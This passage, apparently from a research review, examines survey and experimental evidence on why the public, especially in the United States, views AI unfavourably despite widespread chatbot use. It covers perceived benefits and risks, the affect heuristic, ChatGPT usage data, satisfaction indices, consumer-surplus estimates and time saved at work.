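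The survey also included a question much like the one that researchers used to identify "absolutist" opponents of GM food. In response, 27% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 50% disagreed. In the 2016 American survey on GM food, about 45% of all respondents opposed it and would prohibit it whatever the benefits. The wording differs, and people may not mean such answers literally, but the results suggest that fewer Americans reject AI regardless of its benefits than rejected GM food on those terms.

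*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports weights for benefits and risks from a larger and newer sample. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated four possible benefits of AI to society, such as economic growth and better crisis management by governments, and four risks, including unemployment and threats to humanity's existence. The researchers used these ratings to predict how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention.

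On a seven-point scale, support for military AI was 0.45 points higher for each extra point of perceived benefit. Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor in the model, well ahead of general willingness to use military force (0.17). People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive (+0.10), although Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite before collecting the data.

Researchers offer two explanations for the link between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use. People who think AI is dangerous may want their own army to have it because they expect rival armies to have it too. Or a high risk rating may partly mean that a person thinks AI is important. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement, which would raise their ratings of benefits, risks and military uses alike.

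This study is weaker evidence about hostility to AI than its size suggests, because someone can dislike AI and still want their country's army to use it. The positive weight for risk probably wouldn't have appeared if the researchers had asked for people's overall opinion of AI. Perceived benefit is more likely to affect answers to both questions in a similar way, but the study doesn't test that.

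### Benefits, fear and regulation

People can also like AI and still want the law to restrict it. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) examined this in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, using a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, so their data are also early. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows connect answers that directly help to predict one another, and used it to calculate how much of the variation in one answer each of the others could account for. These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

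How strongly people agreed that AI will make everyday life easier accounted for 49.6% of the variation in whether they saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both, more than any other answer. Interest in AI came second, at 37.3%. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier, 68% saw it as an opportunity and 15% as a risk. Among those who strongly disagreed, 15% saw it as an opportunity and 66% as a risk.

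The belief that AI would make life easier accounted for 0.0% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI, but 90% wanted them, which left little variation to explain. It did make some difference to how strict people thought the rules should be, though. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier, 26% thought the European Union's planned AI regulation was not strict enough, compared with 39% of those who strongly disagreed. So a company that convinces people its AI is useful may improve their opinion of AI, but they may still want it regulated.

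The most surprising result is that people's belief that AI will make life easier accounted for 41.0% of the variation in their fear that it will become uncontrollable. Among those who strongly disagreed that AI would make life easier, 64% strongly agreed that they feared losing control of it, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed that it would. Whether a chatbot can help with someone's paperwork has almost no bearing on whether humanity will keep control of AI, so something else is probably influencing both beliefs.

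Cremaschi and colleagues' diagram fits this suspicion. Its arrow runs from seeing AI as an opportunity to believing it will make life easier, the reverse of the direction the missing-benefits explanation requires. The arrow comes from a single survey, so it is not proof either way.

### The affect heuristic

Psychologists noticed long before chatbots existed that people usually judge riskier things to be less beneficial. We might instead expect risk and benefit to be unrelated, or to rise together, because useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, while people tend to abandon those that are both dangerous and useless. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse relationship was linked to how a person felt about the technology in general. Relying on such feelings to judge risk and benefit is called the affect heuristic, and it may also have shaped answers about GM food.

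Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this idea with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They reasoned that consulting a feeling is quicker than weighing pros and cons, so people in a hurry should rely more on feeling. As expected, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when participants were under time pressure.

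Their other experiment tested cause and effect by telling people only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits, then measuring whether their opinion of the other changed. If people relied on a general feeling, learning that natural gas is useful should make them like it more and therefore judge it less dangerous, which shouldn't happen if they reasoned only from the facts. The results largely suggested that people relied on a general feeling.

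Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a description that presented either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated the technologies again. Descriptions of high risk lowered perceived benefit, and descriptions of low risk raised it. Descriptions of high benefit lowered perceived risk, but descriptions of low benefit did not change it.

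If that exception also holds for AI, showing people a real benefit could make it seem safer, but a lack of benefits would not by itself make it seem dangerous. Something else, such as expected job losses or distrust, would then have to explain why so many people think AI is risky.

Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that emotion is the reason one judgement affects the other. People might instead reason, for example, that regulators would not allow a useful product to be sold if it were very dangerous. Either way, information about one side changed opinions of the other, which is what would matter to a company planning to advertise AI's benefits.

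### What this means for messages about benefits

We can use the German data to estimate roughly how much such advertising could improve opinion of AI. When benefit and risk are both measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's ratings differ, the correlations that Brauner and colleagues report imply weights of about 0.66 for benefit and −0.33 for risk in people's overall opinion. Benefit and risk have a correlation of −0.64. If this arises entirely because seeing more benefit makes people see less risk, raising perceived benefit by one standard deviation would improve overall opinion by 0.87 standard deviations, with 0.66 coming directly and 0.21 through lower perceived risk.

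If the affect heuristic instead explained the whole pattern, the survey answers would look the same. But telling people about a benefit would change their opinion only if it changed how they felt about AI, and a statement about productivity might not do that.

Participants in Brauner and colleagues' survey answered quickly, which probably made their feelings count for more. Half finished the questionnaire, which included 75 ratings and questions about personality, in under ten minutes, leaving less than eight seconds for each rating. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures quick judgements rather than careful assessments. In Finucane's experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits.

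Both accounts may be partly true, since people can like a product because it helped them and then think better of its other features. The survey can't show how much of the 0.66 each account explains, but an experiment that told people about a specific benefit of AI could.

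## What users get from AI and how satisfied they are

The surveys in the previous section measured how useful people think AI is, not how useful it has been to them. Brian Chesky is right that companies need better products if AI does little for most people. But if it already helps them without their noticing or crediting it, a better product might go unnoticed too.

### What people ask chatbots

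The most detailed evidence on everyday use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists. They used a language model to sort a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose. By July 2025, when their data end, about 10% of the world's adults had started using ChatGPT.

In June 2024, slightly more than half of the messages were unrelated to work. A year later the share was 73%. Work use grew 3.4-fold over that year, and personal use grew eightfold. David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the study, wrote in his newsletter forklightning that more than two-thirds of the growth in personal use came from existing users. People seem to have found more personal uses for ChatGPT the longer they had it.

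Most of these uses were ordinary. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness plans, made up 28.3% of messages. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2%, compared with 4.2% for programming and 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. Writing made up 28.1%, and more than half of that was translating or editing text the user had supplied. Another 21.3% were requests for information, the use closest to a web search. Deming told the Harvard Gazette in *The fear* (2025) that the picture was "more wholesome and practical than I expected".

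OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026. The data cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the files, which contain classifications of a million messages from adults each month.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
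|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The work share has probably fallen less than it appears. OpenAI's figures leave out employer-provided accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and some work may have moved to those.

Researchers outside the company have found a similar mix. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, about 74,000 Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects. It was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, and 22% involved it in some way, including emotional support. Nearly half of the panel had at least one conversation that touched on health, and many people already ask ChatGPT the sort of questions that Chesky wants an on-demand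 doctor to answer. Political conversations were often practical too, with 53% concerning the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. People who volunteer a year of their conversations may not be typical, but the panel is good evidence that ordinary people have found uses for AI.

Much of this help replaces something people already had, such as a search engine, a recipe book or a friend who understands tax forms. They gain only as much as the chatbot improves on their next best option. That gain could be large for someone who can't get a doctor's appointment and close to nothing for someone looking up a recipe, and message counts don't measure it.

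### How satisfied users are

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which rates more than 400 companies from 0 to 100, scored AI platforms for the first time in 2026, and the results suggest that people find them acceptable. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) reports an average of 73 across six platforms, from a survey of 2,711 US adults. That is the same score as energy utilities and lower than airlines, social media and mortgage lenders. Google's Gemini scored highest at 76, and ChatGPT and Claude both scored 73.

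Paying users are more satisfied, with ChatGPT's subscribers giving it 80 and Gemini's giving it 82. Subscribers get better models, but they also already liked the product enough to buy it, so the gap doesn't show that a subscription would satisfy everyone else.

Generation Z gave the lowest score, 69, compared with 74 for every older generation. ACSI attributes this to their using AI for harder tasks, such as long pieces of writing and data analysis, where it performs less consistently. Pew found that concern about AI has risen most since 2023 among adults under 30. Disappointing results could have contributed, although young people have other reasons to worry, including their job prospects.

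Only 44% of ACSI's respondents had used an AI platform recently, so the index doesn't measure satisfaction among the majority, and it leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave it up. A YouGov survey partly corrects for this by including former users. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports net satisfaction scores of 56.2 for Claude and 46.5 for Gemini from March to July 2026. So even with some former users counted, satisfied users of the leading products clearly outnumber dissatisfied ones.

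AI companies' own data look more favorable but call for more caution. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. That figure excludes anyone who opened an account and then sent nothing for 28 days, the people most likely to have seen no use for ChatGPT.

Chatterji and colleagues also had a model judge from the conversations whether users were satisfied. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025, according to a summary in Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. The ratio of good to bad was above 7 for self-expression, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. Media has since become a much larger share of requests.

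The largest interview study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude then sorted their answers. Of those interviewed, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they hoped it would do for them. One German respondent wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, leaving time for painting and poetry, but complained that the opposite had happened.

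Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had already found AI worth continuing to use, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Both would tilt the answers towards praise. A "step towards" a hope is also an easy standard to meet, so it is more telling that almost a fifth of this favourable group said AI had not met it.

About 37% of interviewees described AI's unreliability as a problem for making decisions, and most of them had experienced it themselves. Only 22% praised AI as a help with decisions. Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall view of AI, ahead of unreliability, even though the interviewees used AI and mostly felt they had gained from it.

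### What people would accept to give AI up

Economists can measure the benefit as consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and uses it free has a surplus of $30 a month. Sales figures can't measure this surplus when most people pay nothing, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked users how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI.

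In March 2026 the researchers asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each amount. The area under that curve, up to $500, gives the average value users place on a month of access. For example, someone who would accept no less than $50 would refuse every smaller offer, and so counts as $50 in the average.

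The average came to $124.50 a month. The researchers took the number of users from a separate survey, in which 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The annual total is then:

115.33 million users × $124.50 × 12 months = $172.3 billion

The same method gave $116.2 billion for July 2025. The newest estimate, in Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. Nguyen, who worked on the original study, reports that the average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users. If the average was below $124.50, a total of $183 billion implies at least 122 million users.

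Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare these sums with the roughly $14.2 billion that generative AI earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, which suggests that users capture far more of the value of these products than the companies do. But public opinion barely moved as the estimated surplus grew by 58% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 50% to 52%.

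One reason could be that most users hardly felt the gain. Users wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but the median was only $11.48. The half who wanted that much or less, some 58 million people, account for less than 5% of the total measured benefit. The 12% who refused even $500 account for nearly half of it, counting each of them at $500.

For the typical user the benefit is real but fairly small, and users seem well aware of its size, since they put a dollar value on it themselves. The median value is growing, from $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024 to a few dollars in July 2025 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues give both $3.39 and $2.27) and $11.48 by March 2026.

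The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and people may name a different price when no money changes hands. They came from Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members spend a lot of time online. If they use AI more than other users do, the average is too high, because frequent use was the best predictor of a high valuation. This may not matter much, as 44% of the sample called themselves frequent users, and about half of chatbot users in the Pew Research Center's February survey used one daily. The estimate could also be too low, because it excludes any amount above $500 that the keenest users would have demanded, and the total leaves out everyone over 64.

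The question also asks people to imagine losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A student may need a chatbot mainly because classmates have one, and might happily give it up if they all did too. That student would have a high surplus without any reason to be grateful for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't subtract this or any other harm, such as lost expertise, and they say their estimate is not a full account of AI's effect on welfare.

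### Time saved at work and who keeps it

The other common measure of benefit is time saved. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate it every quarter from a nationally representative online survey. They ask workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. They divide the hours saved by the hours of all workers, including those who don't use AI. In the first quarter of 2026 the saving was 2.16% of all working hours, up from 1.62% a year earlier. For someone on a 40-hour week, that would be about 52 minutes.

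Many workers save no time, while some save much more than 52 minutes. In a November 2024 survey by the same team, summarised by the technology think tank ITIF (2025), 20.5% of those who had used AI in the past week said it saved them four hours or more, as did 33.5% of daily users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but that some people use it for far more tasks than others who do similar work.

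All these figures depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. In Anthropic's interviews, half of the respondents mentioned saving time as a benefit, and 37% had already experienced it. Another 18%, nearly all speaking from experience, mentioned what Anthropic calls illusory productivity, meaning that checking the AI's work used up the time saved or that others came to expect more. A French freelance programmer said the ratio of work to rest had not changed: "You just have to run faster and faster to stay in place."

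Workers can keep the time AI saves them only if their employer lets them. Bick and colleagues' question can't show whether people went home early, did something more interesting or were given another task. Anthropic examined who benefits in a later analysis of its interviews, reported by the technology site Rocking Robots. Most people who named a beneficiary said they themselves gained time, new abilities or a wider range of work, while 10% said employers or clients were demanding more output. About 80% of senior professionals said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. The interviewees had chosen to have a personal Claude account, so they probably had more control over how they used AI than people whose employers introduced it for everyone.

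People would notice a gain in income more easily than a few saved minutes, but such gains are rarer. In the December interviews, 19% of respondents described an economic gain they had already experienced. The rate was 47% among entrepreneurs, small business owners and others who work for themselves, and 14% among employees of institutions. Most Americans work for someone else, and AI usually helps them write emails faster or make documents clearer without raising their pay.

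The general public's expectations are modest too. When ACSI asked people about the benefits of AI, 39% named better access to information and 29% named saving time. Only 17% named better health care, the kind of benefit Chesky and Dario Amodei both put their hopes in.

### Chatbots that people did not choose

The evidence so far concerns tools that people mostly opened themselves, but they also encounter AI when a company puts it between them and its staff or adds it to something they already own. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that they were about three times more likely to use an outside AI tool than the company's own chatbot to resolve a customer service problem. Some may have already had ChatGPT open, but the result suggests that many people object less to asking a machine for help than to using the one a company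 gives them.

Other sources contain similar hints. In the YouGov survey, Siri, which comes installed on Apple's devices, ranked near the bottom of the ten best-known assistants for satisfaction, although Grok, which people have to seek out, did badly too. A Dutch office worker told Anthropic's interviewer that if companies build AI mainly to advertise, spy on people and churn out dull content, the smart devices in daily life will all work slightly against their owners. ACSI's respondents worried most often about having less contact with other people (43%), ahead of losing their own jobs (31%). For many people, the most direct experience of that lost contact will have been a customer service bot.

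Estimates of consumer surplus mostly miss encounters with customer service bots and AI search results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their respondents may not have had these features in mind, and they give this as a reason why their $172 billion estimate may be too low. That assumes people value the features. Someone who has spent twenty minutes trying to get past a bot to reach a human might pay to be rid of it, and including that person's answer would lower the total.

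## Why people who use AI can still disapprove of it

If people reject AI because it doesn't benefit them, those who do benefit should like it more, and public opinion should be more favorable in countries where people expect to benefit. Most users do gain something, although the typical user would give up AI for a month for about $11.

In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that half of American adults use chatbots, but only 23% expect AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, and 31% expect a negative one.

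The 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect harm to society could be entirely different people, so these totals don't show whether anyone both uses AI and disapproves of it. Among adults under 30, though, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect harm to society, so at least 14% must do both. That is at least one in five of the young users.

### Users and non-users

Users are still friendlier to AI than non-users, as the missing-benefits explanation predicts. In the summer Annenberg survey, people who had not used AI in the past month were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect it to harm the country. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports a similar pattern from a late 2024 survey that Gallup ran with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. People who said they had used an AI product in the past week were generally more positive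 about AI's effects, except on the spread of false information, where users and non-users gave similar answers. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025), a study of computing students, also found a moderate link between heavier use and warmer attitudes, although college and university students reported more critical changes of mind than high school students did.

The reasons non-users give for avoiding chatbots are some of the best evidence that hostility to AI comes from unclear everyday benefits. In the full results of the February survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 60% of people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason. Concern about personal information came next (54%), then doubts about accuracy (45%). Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

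However, use of AI is a poor measure of how much people gain from it. In the same results, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots helped them be productive, and 58% said chatbots kept them better informed. But 74% said chatbots made no difference to their happiness, and 15% said chatbots hurt their relationships, compared with 13% who said they helped. Only 36% enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, and 25% enjoyed it not too much or not at all. Many users seem to find chatbots useful without loving them, much as people do with office software.

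Groups that use chatbots at the same rate can also have very different opinions of AI. The table gives the share of each group that expects AI to have a positive effect over 20 years and the share that expects a negative one.

| Group | Use chatbots | Own life, positive / negative | Society, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 23% / 31% | 16% / 40% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 20% / 37% | 14% / 48% |
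| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 17% / 28% | 15% / 35% |
| Men | 50% | 29% / 27% | 22% / 36% |
| Women | 47% | 17% / 33% | 11% / 43% |
| Lower income | 41% | 17% / 32% | 14% / 40% |
| Upper income | 66% | 34% / 24% | 23% / 33% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 41% / 20% | 30% / 24% |

Adults under 30, upper-income adults and Asian adults all use chatbots at about the same rate. Asian adults are about twice as likely to expect AI to improve their lives as to harm them, while for young adults it is nearly the reverse. Pew's Asian sample covers only English speakers, but the difference remains after accounting for age, sex, income and education. Whether people have tried chatbots therefore doesn't explain why these groups expect different things from AI.

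The difference between men and women fits the missing-benefits explanation better. They use chatbots at almost the same rate, but 35% of men say chatbots make them more productive, compared with 25% of women. Men are also 12 percentage points more likely to expect AI to be good for them. Women may benefit less from chatbots, perhaps because fewer of them use chatbots every day (20%, compared with 27% of men). Or they may dislike AI more and therefore rate its help lower.

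### One verdict for society and another for oneself

Every group in the table is more negative about society than about its members' own lives. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gives all adults a balance of −8 for themselves and −24 for society, a drop of 16 points. The drop is also 16 points for men and for women, 17 for adults under 30, 15 for Asian adults and 20 for upper-income adults, although these groups' balances for themselves differ widely. It is smaller among older adults (9 points) and lower-income adults (11 points).

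This drop from personal to social approval is so regular that it looks more like a habit of judgement than a response to anything AI has done. Americans judged both the twentieth century and the internet this way. In Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), 63% said their own life was better than their family's had been in the 1950s, but only 44% said life in the United States had got better. In January 2018, 88% of internet users called the internet mostly good for them personally and 70% called it good for society, according to Pew's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good*. Most people still approved of the internet, so the gap alone can't explain hostility to AI. Unlike the internet, AI gets a slightly negative verdict even on its personal effects.

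People have good reasons to judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. They know from experience whether a chatbot saved them an hour, but they have to rely on news and other people's accounts to learn what AI is doing to schools or elections. Some harms also appear only when many people use a tool. One person who makes a fake photograph as a joke does little damage, but if millions do it, people have reason to doubt any photograph.

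The Gallup and Telescope survey suggests that heavier users see both harms and benefits in AI. Maese reports that 75% of people who used five or six common products with AI in them expected AI to worsen the spread of false information, compared with 64% of those who used the fewest. These heavy users were also more positive about AI in medicine (63% compared with 54%). A person can hold both opinions without contradiction. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey about chatbots, 77% of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

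A company that persuades people with a better product that AI will benefit them might also improve their view of its effect on society, since groups that expect more good for themselves also expect more for society. But upper-income Americans, who are favourable about their own prospects by 10 points, are still unfavourable about society's by 10.

### AI that people don't notice

People can also benefit from AI without knowing it, and then they have no reason to credit it. When Gallup and Telescope asked nearly 4,000 adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. They then asked about six kinds of AI-enabled product: weather forecasts, streaming services, online shopping, social media, navigation apps and voice assistants. That week, 99% had used at least one, and 83% had used at least four. Half of the people who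 said they had used no AI had used five or six.

The 99% depends on a broad definition. The survey defined AI as computer systems that can do tasks which normally require human intelligence, and a person who looked up tomorrow's rain may reasonably not think of that as using AI. When Pew asked people in February what kind of AI first came to mind, chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Only 2% each mentioned virtual assistants and social media. People who tell a pollster what they think of AI are therefore probably judging chatbots and whatever they have heard about the future, rather than everyday tools such as satnav.

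Labelling these products as AI would probably do little to improve AI's reputation. Americans have already become more aware of the AI around them. The share who said they interacted with it at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026, but overall concern did not change. Some of the six products may also be poor advertisements for AI. Few people who worry about social media's effects on teenagers would think better of AI on learning that it chooses the posts.

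### AI that people didn't choose

Other people notice the AI and would rather not have it. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results whether or not users ask for them. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. Any broad measure of adoption would count these people as AI users, but their use doesn't show that they wanted the summaries.

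Employers can leave people with little choice about using AI. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, an article for the technology site Futurism, suggests that use and approval may have diverged because many people have to use AI at work and their bosses are often keener on it than they are. This is a plausible guess, but he gives no figures for it. Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but it did not ask whether they could have refused.

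Some experimental evidence suggests that choice affects how much people get from AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study where people talked to an AI every day for four weeks. Emotional support is an unusual use, and the same may not hold for using AI with a spreadsheet.

Competition can push people into using AI without anyone ordering them to. A student may need a chatbot mainly because classmates have one, and job applicants may have to use AI for their cover letters once others do, even though nobody's chances improve.

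This would explain why adults under 30 use AI heavily but have a low opinion of it, since students and people early in their careers compete with one another. But worry about work would also explain it. In the Gallup and Telescope survey, 78% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm Americans' chances of getting good jobs, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. To distinguish the two explanations, a pollster would have to ask users whether they would want AI if others didn't use it.

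### Whether using AI changes opinions

Few studies can show whether using AI makes people friendlier to it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and 12.4% were survey experiments, which usually vary what people read rather than give them AI to use. The review's breakdown of methods has no category for panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly.

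The best experiment took place in Britain in July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave three office tasks to 1,041 working-age adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers randomly chose 504 people and encouraged them to use ChatGPT, and told the other 537 not to use it.

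Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it. The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. They had also expected ChatGPT to increase people's fear of losing their jobs, but it made no difference on average.

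Participants became less afraid for humanity even though they had only done office tasks. In the earlier German telephone survey, people who believed AI makes life easier tended to be less afraid of losing control of it. The British experiment suggests that this link exists at least partly because useful experience with AI reduces fear, as the affect heuristic would predict.

Participants who had used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues think this is because participants expected to gain from AI themselves but saw that others might lose. If so, people can come to expect AI to be better for them than for others after half an hour with a chatbot they found useful.

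People in the experiment answered within minutes of finishing the tasks, so it can't show whether the effect lasted a week. Everyone already had an account, although 23% said they never used it, so the effect on complete beginners could be larger. Using ChatGPT seems to have made men 10 points more likely to agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and women only about 1 point more likely, but the sample was too small to be sure the difference is real.

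A smaller experiment from April 2023 found less change. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested 220 people, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot. The conversation made people enjoy the chatbot more and fear it less. It also reduced their fear of AI in medicine, but it didn't change their hopes for AI's effect on society. This may not contradict the British result. With about 110 people in each group, the groups' answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by around 13 points to stand out from chance, so the study could easily have missed a change of 5 to 8 points.

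These results help explain why rising use has not visibly softened American opinion. Chatbot use grew by 16 points between August 2024 and February 2026. If trying a chatbot makes 8 in every 100 new users friendlier to AI, the effect on the whole public is 0.16 × 8, or about 1.3 points, which is less than the margin of error in Pew's polls. Even if use caused the whole 25-point gap between Annenberg's heavy users and non-users, the effect would be 0.16 × 25, or 4 points, which modest bad news about AI could cancel out. Flat opinion is therefore weak evidence that useful products don't improve people's views of AI, but it suggests that any improvement is too slow to shift public opinion by itself.

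Panel studies give a less positive picture than the British experiment. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* describes a survey that asked the same people about AI in medicine twice. Those who were undecided in the first round were more likely to see benefits in the second if they had tried ChatGPT in between, but overall attitudes became slightly more cautious. Participants chose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so curiosity may have led some people both to try it and to warm to AI.

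Pew found a similar pattern. Among people who have heard a lot about AI, 29% expect it to be good for them, compared with 17% of those who have heard a little, but 31% of both groups expect it to be bad for them. The difference comes almost entirely from the share who aren't sure (12% against 24%). Familiarity with AI may persuade undecided people without changing critics' minds.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. On five-point scales, their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. As they grew more dependent on AI, they seem to have felt less strongly about it in either direction. The group is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that daily use makes people like AI more.

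Using AI can change what people prefer without making them approve of it. In the four-week study of daily conversations, the share of people who would rather discuss personal matters with AI than with a human rose from 25% to 32%. Most of the increase came from people assigned to talk about personal matters or about anything they liked. Someone can come to prefer confiding in a chatbot and still think a society full of such people would be sad.

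### Richer countries and poorer ones

The prediction about countries looks right at first. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research to the public, compared 2025 polls that Ipsos conducted for Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. In every country with income per person below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. People in richer countries such as the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands were more cautious. The main exception was Singapore, which is rich but optimistic.

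Ipsos asks people to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, so the answers already reflect their overall opinion of AI. Using those answers to show that countries expecting benefits are friendlier to AI is nearly circular. A fair test would measure expected personal gain separately from overall opinion.

Pew asked about concern and excitement in its 2025 survey, which is a different question, and the income pattern is weaker in the results. Concern exceeded excitement in every country except South Korea and Israel, both of which are rich. India and Nigeria were also among the least worried. Economics Observatory concludes that the optimistic countries have less in common than the sceptical ones, which include most of the English-speaking world.

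The pattern also reverses inside the United States, where richer people are friendlier to AI. Upper-income Americans are twice as likely as lower-income ones to expect it to benefit them. If expected benefit explains both patterns, it must rise with income within a country but fall with income between countries. This is possible, since a well-paid American may expect to do better than her neighbours, while an Indian worker may expect AI to provide services that the country has lacked. But this explanation needs evidence.

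A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. It offers three possible reasons. Poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. People in richer countries may know more about the dangers of information technology. And generative AI affects service work, which employs more people in richer countries. Only the first reason is about benefits, and the other two fit the expected-harms explanation at least as well.

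Recent growth might matter more than income. South Korea and Singapore became rich within living memory, and new technology came with better pay for much of the population. People who lived through that have reason to expect it again. But there are only three rich exceptions to explain, so many other explanations would fit them too.

Trust in government could also affect attitudes to AI, and it could explain those in Singapore, where trust is high. The United States allows a rough test, because confidence in government there depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats are now 13 points less confident than Republicans, but only 6 points more likely to expect AI to harm society. Trust in government may therefore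 matter, but its effect seems too small to account for the large differences between countries.

Some of those differences probably come from the samples. Ipsos interviews people online, and in poorer countries people who are online tend to be younger, richer and better educated. In Pew's 2025 data, younger adults were less concerned than older ones in every country, so such samples would understate concern. Low awareness could also make a country look less concerned, even in surveys that cover the whole population. Among the few Americans who have heard nothing about AI, half aren't sure how it will affect society and only 25% expect harm, compared with 40% of all adults.

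### How Americans received the internet

Americans welcomed the internet far more readily than they have welcomed AI. In the spring of 1999, Pew asked half of a sample of 1,546 adults whether the internet had been a change for the better or the worse. Of those asked, 69% said better, 18% said worse and 7% said it had not made much difference. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 9% said AI does more good than harm and 39% said it does more harm than good.

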